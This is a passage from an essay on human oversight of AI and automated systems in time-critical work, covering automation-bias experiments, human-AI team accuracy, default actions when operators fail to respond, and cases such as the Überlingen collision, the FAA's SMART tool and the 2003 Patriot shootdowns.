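Experts doing realistic work seem less prone to automation bias than the people in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little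 reason to check the advice.

### Advice under time pressure

The most informative recent experiment with trained staff comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside them. In both sessions, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

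| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgments reversed to match wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversals | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight given to the AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI improved the estimates on average. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often it changed the experts' judgment on whether the tumour share was above 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. The experts switched to match the AI's judgment 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. An aid that reduces the average error can therefore still do harm near a decision threshold.

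The 38 harmful reversals were about 7% of the 560 judgments with AI, and the countdown didn't make them more frequent. It may have made them more serious, but each group had only 19 reversals, and the researchers did not test that difference statistically. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give slightly different estimates when they see the same image again two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

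The increase in the weight given to the AI was statistically significant, but part of it may have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates were worse under time pressure. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites a face-matching experiment in which people were right about 60% of the time when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% of the time when they saw them for 2 seconds. If they favoured neither answer, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5 at the shorter time and 2.6 at the longer. Someone with a d′ of 0.5 should usually follow a good aid.

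Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test three years earlier.

On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description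 made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' training, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, while the public got 52%, barely above chance, and so had more reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates control for practice scores, but five practice images give only a rough measure of skill.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. With five easier images per cadet and AI advice on four-ninths of them, there should have been about 524 trials, and the analysis includes 516.

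Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, measured how long it takes to overrule an AI, using a simulated air traffic task in which people had to detect conflicts. Participants made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they worked without one. When they rejected wrong advice and answered correctly, they took longer than on matched cases without an aid. In a time-critical job, that delay can cause a failure even if the operator recognizes that the advice is wrong.

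Researchers have less evidence on operators who are tired or busy with several tasks. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested specialised military operators who had been awake for about 24 hours and searched for undersea threats while software marked possible targets. The operators were available only briefly, so the researchers could not also test them without the software while they were tired. The researchers had to judge how much the software helped by comparing the results with an earlier experiment.

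### When the pair beats the better partner

Even when AI improves an operator's decisions, the AI alone might have done better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

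Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (effect size 0.54). In one set of experiments they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73% and the pair 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they analysed, and they suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

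Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI on its own. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one control room.

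*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows exactly when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the final decision follows the person and the AI whenever they agree, it can differ from the AI's only when the person overrides it. The pair is therefore more accurate than the AI only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones. It is more accurate than the person only if the person switches to correct advice more often than to wrong advice.

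Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, cover only cases in which the clinician's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Task | Clinicians | AI | Together | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
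| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

The clinician and AI together did better than either alone only in the last three studies, which were also the only ones in which the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians overrode the AI too often. Clinicians who had been right seldom gave in to wrong advice, but those who had been wrong rejected correct advice most of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead describe these four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from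 correcting its mistakes.

A person and an AI can also do better together than either does alone when nobody's safety is at stake. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model did about 10% better than whichever of the two did better alone. But an advantage of this size can disappear if the pair is slower than the AI. For colorectal lesions, the pair was right 80% of the time and the AI alone 73%. If the task had been time-critical and the AI had always answered in time, the AI alone would have done better if more than about 9% of the pair's answers had come too late.

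### Remedies and their cost in time

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that having people decide before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance, probably because they have to examine the case themselves. This may not help operators who already give the AI too little weight. Clinicians decided first in all seven medical studies, and in five of them they rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their initial decisions. None of the seven compared this order with showing the advice first, so the order may not have been the cause.

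Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes time. If a controller needs 20 seconds to reach a decision and 5 more to compare it with the AI's, the whole process takes 25 seconds, however fast the AI is. That might be acceptable when a tool predicts a conflict several minutes ahead, but not when a driver has 7 seconds to take over.

Explanations of AI advice have mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. An operator with seconds to respond would need an explanation they can check at a glance, such as the point on the radar screen where two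 flight paths cross.

Showing the AI's confidence takes less time, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from it either. The theory suggests the possible gain in sensitivity is small. If the AI showed the full strength of its evidence instead of only giving an alert or staying silent, the best combined sensitivity would be √(*d′H*² + *d′A*²). For a person with a sensitivity of 1 and an AI with a sensitivity of 2.3, this is about 2.5, compared with 2.4 when the AI only gives an alert or stays silent.

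Confidence may be more useful for deciding which alerts to handle first. In the example with 2,093 alerts, the AI could mark its strongest alerts red and the rest amber. If it set the threshold so that half of the red alerts were real, there would be about 138 of them, containing 69 of the 95 real dangers. The other 26 would be among the 1,955 amber alerts. An operator with a few seconds could respond to every red alert and leave the amber ones for a colleague with more time, at the risk of reaching those 26 dangers too late. This works only if the AI's confidence remains accurate in the situations the operator faces.

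Another approach is to divide the work so that the operator and the AI don't both judge every case. The 2026 meta-analysis found that pairs did better when they handled different parts of a task, although this was also only a correlation. An operator at 1 who checks every decision by an AI at 2.3 adds delay but almost no accuracy. The same operator can add much more when they know something the AI doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases. A formula may correctly predict that someone goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows the person has just broken a leg can do better. An air traffic controller who has heard a pilot report engine trouble over the radio may have good reason to overrule software that has only the radar data.

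## Who has the authority to decide, and what happens if nobody answers

An operator with good reason to overrule an AI also needs the authority and the time to do so. If the operator does not answer in time, the system follows a default that its designers chose long before the operator's shift began.

### The default when no answer comes

| Arrangement | First move | Time to respond | If no answer comes |
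|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI makes a suggestion | Until it is too late to avoid the danger | No action |
| Management by consent | AI proposes an action | Until the proposal goes out of date | No action |
| Management by exception, with a veto | AI announces an action | A set period, such as 30 seconds | AI acts |
| Management by exception, on request | AI asks for help | Until the AI reaches its limits | Fallback, such as stopping |

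Requiring consent keeps the AI from acting alone, but a proposal can become unsafe while it waits for approval because the aircraft keep moving. At 480 knots an airliner covers 4 nautical miles in 30 seconds, so a heading that was safe when the software calculated it may cause a conflict by the time the controller approves it. The software therefore has to recalculate or withdraw old proposals, sometimes while the controller is still reading them.

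The default matters more when operators often fail to answer in time. Suppose the AI's proposals are right with probability *q*, the operator's answers are right with probability *s*, and a share *u* of proposals get no answer in time. If doing nothing is the right choice whenever a proposal is wrong, the chance of a right outcome is

*Consent: (1 − u)s + u(1 − q)*

*Exception: (1 − u)s + uq*

The operator's own decisions add the same amount to both, so the difference is *u*(2*q* − 1). The table applies this to an operator who is busy 70% of the time and takes 20 seconds per request on average, as in the earlier queueing example. The AI is right 90% of the time and the operator 95%.

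| Time allowed | Proposals unanswered | Right outcome under consent | Right outcome under exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 74% | 32% | 91% |
| 60 seconds | 41% | 60% | 93% |
| 5 minutes | 1% | 94% | 95% |

The default, meaning what the system does if nobody answers, hardly matters when the operator has five minutes to respond. With only 20 seconds, it determines the outcome in about three-quarters of cases, and requiring the operator's consent before the AI acts gives the right outcome only a third of the time, even though the operator is a better judge than the AI.

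This assumes that acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act are equally bad. If acting wrongly does *K* times as much harm, the AI should act by default only if *q* is greater than *K*/(1 + *K*). An AI that is right 90% of the time could turn airliners by default unless an unnecessary turn was more than nine times as bad as a missed one, and it is usually far less bad. For weapons, however, the 30-second veto in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment would be very hard to justify outside a simulator at that accuracy.

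Silence is also ambiguous, because an operator who doesn't veto an action may agree with it, may not have looked at it, or may have lost the connection. A designer can ask operators to press a key when they have seen a proposal, though this adds to their workload. If nobody presses it, the AI can take a holding action that is safe for a few minutes and easy to reverse, such as levelling off a climbing aircraft.

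### The Überlingen collision

Defaults are more complicated when a person and a machine can both give instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller responsible for both, in Zurich, was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also guiding a delayed airliner towards Friedrichshafen. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

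Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. The units on two converging aircraft exchange signals, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
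| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report that they are descending because of TCAS |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, because the system did not send them to his screen, and he missed the Boeing crew's report. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

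The BFU found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew had manoeuvred against TCAS. It also found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national and company rules derived from them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important protections against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. A crew with 36 seconds left could reasonably have concluded from this that the controller had priority over TCAS.

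The collision would probably not have happened if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original level when the aircraft collided, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the two would have passed with slightly more than the standard 1,000 feet between them. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Good judgment in either cockpit could not reliably have prevented this, because neither crew knew which instruction the other was following.

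Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. About 100 people were injured. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, made it explicit in its rules that pilots must follow TCAS even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. TCAS is the better choice for the last half-minute before a possible collision because it coordinates both aircraft and updates about once a second. A controller has to wait for the radar to refresh and then speak to the crew on a frequency that someone else may be using.

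### SMART, a planning tool that controllers can ignore

SMART works much earlier than TCAS, usually before take-off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, introduced it on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington. SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, schedules and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and departure times. Ryan reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which sends them on to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to adopt them.

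The government argues that planning is the right place to start. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), controllers often must check many screens and spreadsheets, and the agency reacts to bottlenecks instead of predicting them. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford expects the agency's SMART software to reduce delays and ease controllers' workload. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the software a "planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

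OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who use similar software from the same company, Air Space Intelligence, were sceptical at first but came to see it as an aid to their own decisions. But a dispatcher plans for only one airline, and sceptics doubt that the technology will scale up to all of American airspace.

Critics mainly object to the lack of evidence. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) on 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation, and that some frontline staff had learned of the launch only days before or not at all. They warned of automation bias among overworked controllers and asked the FAA to pause the tool. They also asked whether the government had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI, which would require testing before deployment,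 an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. Representative Don Beyer, one of the critics, had already said that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

The lawmakers also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it. Accounts differ on who may ignore SMART's recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a description of them as recommendations "that controllers can choose to heed or ignore", but in Ryan's account local managers decide. If a manager accepts a reroute that sends ten more aircraft through a sector, the controller has to separate them, even though the software only gave advice.

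The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, 50 days into what the lawmakers understood to be a 90-day evaluation. By the agency's count, 180 flights had taken new routes with the tool's help since September, saving an average of about 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and they saved about 30 hours of flying time altogether. The figures cover only the rerouted flights, so they don't show whether other flights waited longer as a result, and they don't measure safety or controllers' workload.

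Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, noting that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked for the data used to validate SMART and the plan for what happens if it fails. They also mentioned reports that the agency might have punished staff for raising safety concerns. The FAA said it would reply to them directly.

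### AI agents graded as trainee controllers

With SMART, controllers issue the instructions that separate aircraft. The British agents Hawk and Falcon issue those instructions themselves, in simulation. The assessment of these agents is the most direct evidence so far on whether a controller could hand over such decisions.

NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute built the agents and adapted the exam from the five-month NATS basic course. Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises of a kind trainees do not see before their exam. An instructor graded each run on four competencies, using a four-point scale, and explained the grades in writing. A certified assessor then read all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

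| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |

Written feedback helped improve Hawk. After the first round, an assessor noted that its plans seemed short-term, so the developers made it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

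In the safety comments that Carvell and colleagues quote, the assessors report that neither agent let aircraft get too close. Both would have scored perfectly on a test that only counted losses of separation. They failed because they did not always "ensure" separation, which means leaving enough slack to cover a change of wind or a slow pilot, as NATS teaches its students to do. For Hawk, the assessors list six failures to do this and one unsafe instruction.

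The agents left aircraft on converging courses that were safe only if a later instruction separated them. If an agent stops working or the radio fails before that instruction, the operator has to take over with perhaps a minute and a half to work out what the agent had intended. An agent that always kept aircraft on courses that stayed separated without further instructions would give the operator much more time to take over.

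The grades seem fairly reliable. In a separate exercise, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and they agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees. But both agents were prototypes, and Hawk's last assessment was in August 2025, so newer versions may do better. Even a passing agent would only have matched a trainee on part of a basic course, in a fictional sector. The assessment also didn't test an agent and a controller working together, so it can't show how they should share authority.

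*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a third agent, Mallard, designed with the default in mind. Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to the next hour of traffic. It tests each plan against different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes in which aircraft receive no further instructions. If two aircraft come too close in a simulation, Mallard tries giving them complementary instructions, such as a climb for one and a descent for the other, and reruns the simulation to check whether the change has created a conflict with a third. It issues instructions only from a plan that passes every test.

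Mallard depends on airspace with fixed lanes, which leave it fewer options to search. So far, Kent and colleagues have reported only walkthroughs with controllers and tests in simplified scenarios. The design could make it safer when nobody answers, but it would also rule out some efficient routes that are safe only as long as someone keeps giving instructions.

### Fixed authority

The simplest way to settle priority is a rule that everyone learns in advance, like the one for TCAS. Crews can practise it until they follow it without discussion, and each crew can predict what the other will do.

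The rule that crews obey TCAS over the controller works only if nearly every crew follows it. If each of two crews independently obeys TCAS 90% of the time and the controller otherwise, they will follow different authorities in 18% of encounters. At 99%, this falls to 2%. Most of these mismatches would be harmless, because TCAS and the controller often agree.

A short fixed rule is probably better when the parties have seconds to act and can't consult each other, even though it will sometimes give authority to whoever is wrong. TCAS doesn't detect every hazard, for example, and a controller may have information that it lacks. Rules usually deal with this by including exceptions, as the TCAS rule does for manoeuvres that would endanger the aircraft. But each exception requires some judgment, and if there are many, a crew will end up debating which one applies. If the parties have ten minutes,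 they can talk, and a fixed rule is less useful.

### Authority that shifts with workload

A fixed rule also treats an idle operator and an overloaded one alike. Under adaptive automation, the AI takes over some decisions when the operator is busy and returns them when the workload drops. In the queueing example, an operator who is busy 90% of the time takes 200 seconds on average to answer a request. If the AI took over a fifth of the requests, and they were no easier than the rest, the operator would be busy 72% of the time and answer in about 71 seconds.

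When high workload triggers a transfer of authority, the operator has the least attention to spare for noticing it. The operator may assume that the AI is handling a conflict the AI has just handed back, or give an instruction that contradicts one the AI has already sent. Heart rate and the other signals that could trigger the transfer are also unreliable. If workload hovers around the threshold, authority may pass back and forth every few minutes.

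When traffic builds up, air traffic centres split a sector, and a second controller takes over half of it after a briefing and at an agreed moment. An AI could take over tasks in the same way before the operator is overloaded, with the change announced, confirmed and based on forecast traffic. Engineers can prevent rapid switching by setting two thresholds. For example, the AI could take over tasks when the operator's utilisation passes 80% and return them only when it falls below 50%.

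The operator could also decide what to delegate and when, as at level 3 of the SESAR roadmap. This avoids surprises, but an overloaded person may not realise they need help or may lack the time to arrange it. A reasonable compromise would be for the software to suggest the change early and the operator to confirm it. If the operator didn't confirm, authority would stay where it was, so the suggestion would have to come while the operator could still cope alone.

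### Letting the machine override a person

In the last few seconds before an accident, only a machine may be able to act. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. A cockpit video made public in 2016 shows the system recovering the aircraft of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

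A machine can wait much longer than a person before it has to act. An aircraft that dives at angle *γ* and speed *v*, and pulls up with acceleration *a*, loses a height of

*(v²/a)(1 − cos γ)*

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 470 metres of height while pulling out with an upward pull of 4 g (39 metres per second squared). If the pilot needs 3 seconds to respond to a warning, the aircraft loses another 530 metres before the recovery begins, so the warning would have to come at about 1,000 metres. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that warned them that early would give constant false alarms. An automatic recovery can leave the pilot in charge until almost any pilot who intended to pull up would have done so.

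In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor on each plane. The pilots tried to counteract it but could not regain control, and 346 people died. From the cockpit, software that wrongly overrides a pilot can look much like software that is preventing a crash.

The two systems differ in ways a designer can specify. The F-16 system acts only when a person no longer has time to, makes one brief manoeuvre, and lets the pilot cancel it. The 737 MAX software acted minutes before any crash was unavoidable and kept reactivating, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual before the first accident. Automatic override is also unusually well suited to preventing collisions with the ground, because the ground doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always right. An AI that swerves around a pedestrian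 or shuts down part of a power grid may cause another accident, so the case for letting it override an operator is weaker.

### Duty without power

Each of these arrangements can leave an operator responsible for something they can't control. In the example with a 20-second limit, the operator reviews only 26% of the AI's proposals in time. A job description that requires the operator to check every action assigns a duty nobody could fulfil. Working harder helps little, because most of the delay comes from other requests.

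An operator may also be blamed for letting the AI act when it is wrong or for overriding it when it is right. A cautious operator might veto everything they haven't had time to check, which would turn management by exception into a slow form of management by consent. Another might approve everything to avoid holding up the work. Both responses are understandable when operators have too little time to do what is expected of them, but neither gives the organisation the oversight it thinks it has.

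More authority won't help an operator who lacks time or information. The controller at Überlingen had full authority over both aircraft until TCAS intervened, but he had no working visual alert. Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing oversight into layers. Operators correct single actions as they happen. Developers look for patterns over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. On this view, the person who sets a 20-second limit should answer for the proposals that go through unchecked, because only that person can change the limit. The risk is that everyone assumes someone in another layer will catch the problem, so Gaube and colleagues say organisations must assign each task explicitly.

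Another solution is to remove a person's duty when they lose the power to fulfil it. Under international rules, once a pilot reports following a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. In the meantime, the controller is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre. This protects controllers from having to answer for manoeuvres they can't direct, but only if they know the change has taken place. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew's report came 13 seconds before the collision, and the controller never heard it.

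## Procedures, training, staffing and commercial pressure

Procedures are most useful when time is short. For example, people with months to think made it a rule that pilots obey TCAS over a controller, so a crew with half a minute doesn't have to decide which to follow. But procedures work only if an organisation trains its operators to use them and puts enough operators on shift.

### What procedures do when time is short

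Before every take-off, airline pilots decide what they will do if an engine fails. They calculate a speed, V1, from the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, they brake. If it fails later, they continue the take-off, because they may not have enough runway left to stop. At 150 knots the aircraft covers 77 metres a second, so debating the choice for four seconds would use up about 300 metres of runway.

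Procedures also divide the work within a crew. One pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments, calls out anything unusual and reads the checklists. Each knows what the other is doing without asking, and a failure is less likely to take up both pilots' attention.

In a cross-check, a second person confirms what the first has seen or done. Suppose that two operators each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If they examine every case independently, the pair misses only 1%. If in half of the cases the second operator agrees with the first without checking, and examines the rest independently, the pair misses 5.5%. Two operators who rely on the same AI output do even worse when that output is wrong, because neither has any independent evidence.

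A procedure can also specify when the operator must disconnect the AI, so that nobody has to argue for disconnecting it in an emergency. A control room might require this when a sensor the AI depends on fails, or when the AI reverses its advice twice in ten minutes. The operator then has to do the AI's work, so the procedure must include a way to reduce their workload. If a controller can handle 20 aircraft with the AI and 12 without it, someone has to divert or delay the other eight.

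### Where procedures fail

Procedures can cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and even a good procedure helps only once someone recognises the situation it is meant for. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the mistakes of 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant like the one that Abbas and colleagues used. Participants whose alarms were not ranked by importance were unsure which mattered most, so they sometimes opened the wrong procedure and found the right one only after the first had failed.

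Other participants had both an on-screen procedure and an AI that suggested what to do. When they tried to follow both, the two sometimes seemed to conflict, and the participants stopped using the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedure. That is reasonable, but it means they relied on the AI when they were least able to check it.

In the hardest scenario, participants were supposed to call a supervisor, who told them to deal only with the reactor alarm, but all of them kept responding to the other alarms too. Some procedures also required a wait without specifying its length, which tempted participants to act immediately. Amazu and colleagues don't report how often most of the mistakes happened. The participants had only an hour of training, and experienced crews would probably make fewer mistakes, but they too would need to know whether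 the AI or the written procedure had priority.

People also stop following procedures that rarely seem to matter. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft isn't at the right speed and rate of descent by a set height, often 1,000 feet. Research for the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandoned the landing in only about 3% of the approaches that called for it. Nearly all the others landed safely, so pilots learn to treat the rule as optional. Making a second approach also takes extra fuel and time.

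A required check can become a formality. American air defence systems must operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody has clearly defined. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that in practice it can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot air defence missile for more than 35 years. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles.

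The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement, and crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident after the war, reduced its crews' training and experience, and ignored his 1992 paper on the risks.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of one in a million would then be enough to cause a few shootdowns. American units destroyed or probably destroyed all nine missiles they fired at, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley (2007),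 in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that 18% of their engagements were against their own side.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado also didn't answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had lost power. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the pilot and navigator didn't know theirs had failed.

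The Patriot crew had few ways to check the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may have different starting points.

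If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because its flight path would soon have stopped matching the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. But a real missile could have killed the crew while they waited, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

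As a safeguard, commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Under the new procedure, which was at most 11 days old, this had the effect of an order to fire, because in automatic mode a launcher fires as soon as it is ready and has a target. With no ballistic missile at the expected location, the interceptor locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

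In a third incident, a Patriot crew had left their equipment in automatic mode while they took cover, and the system misidentified an F-16 as an enemy. The pilot fired at the Patriot, apparently taking it for an enemy missile site. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that recommended manual operation. According to the briefing, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, so some of their aircraft-tracking skills had "atrophied".

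Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that crews' training never included this information. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Such a crew could cancel a launch, but did not know enough to suspect a mistake and lacked the information to confirm one.

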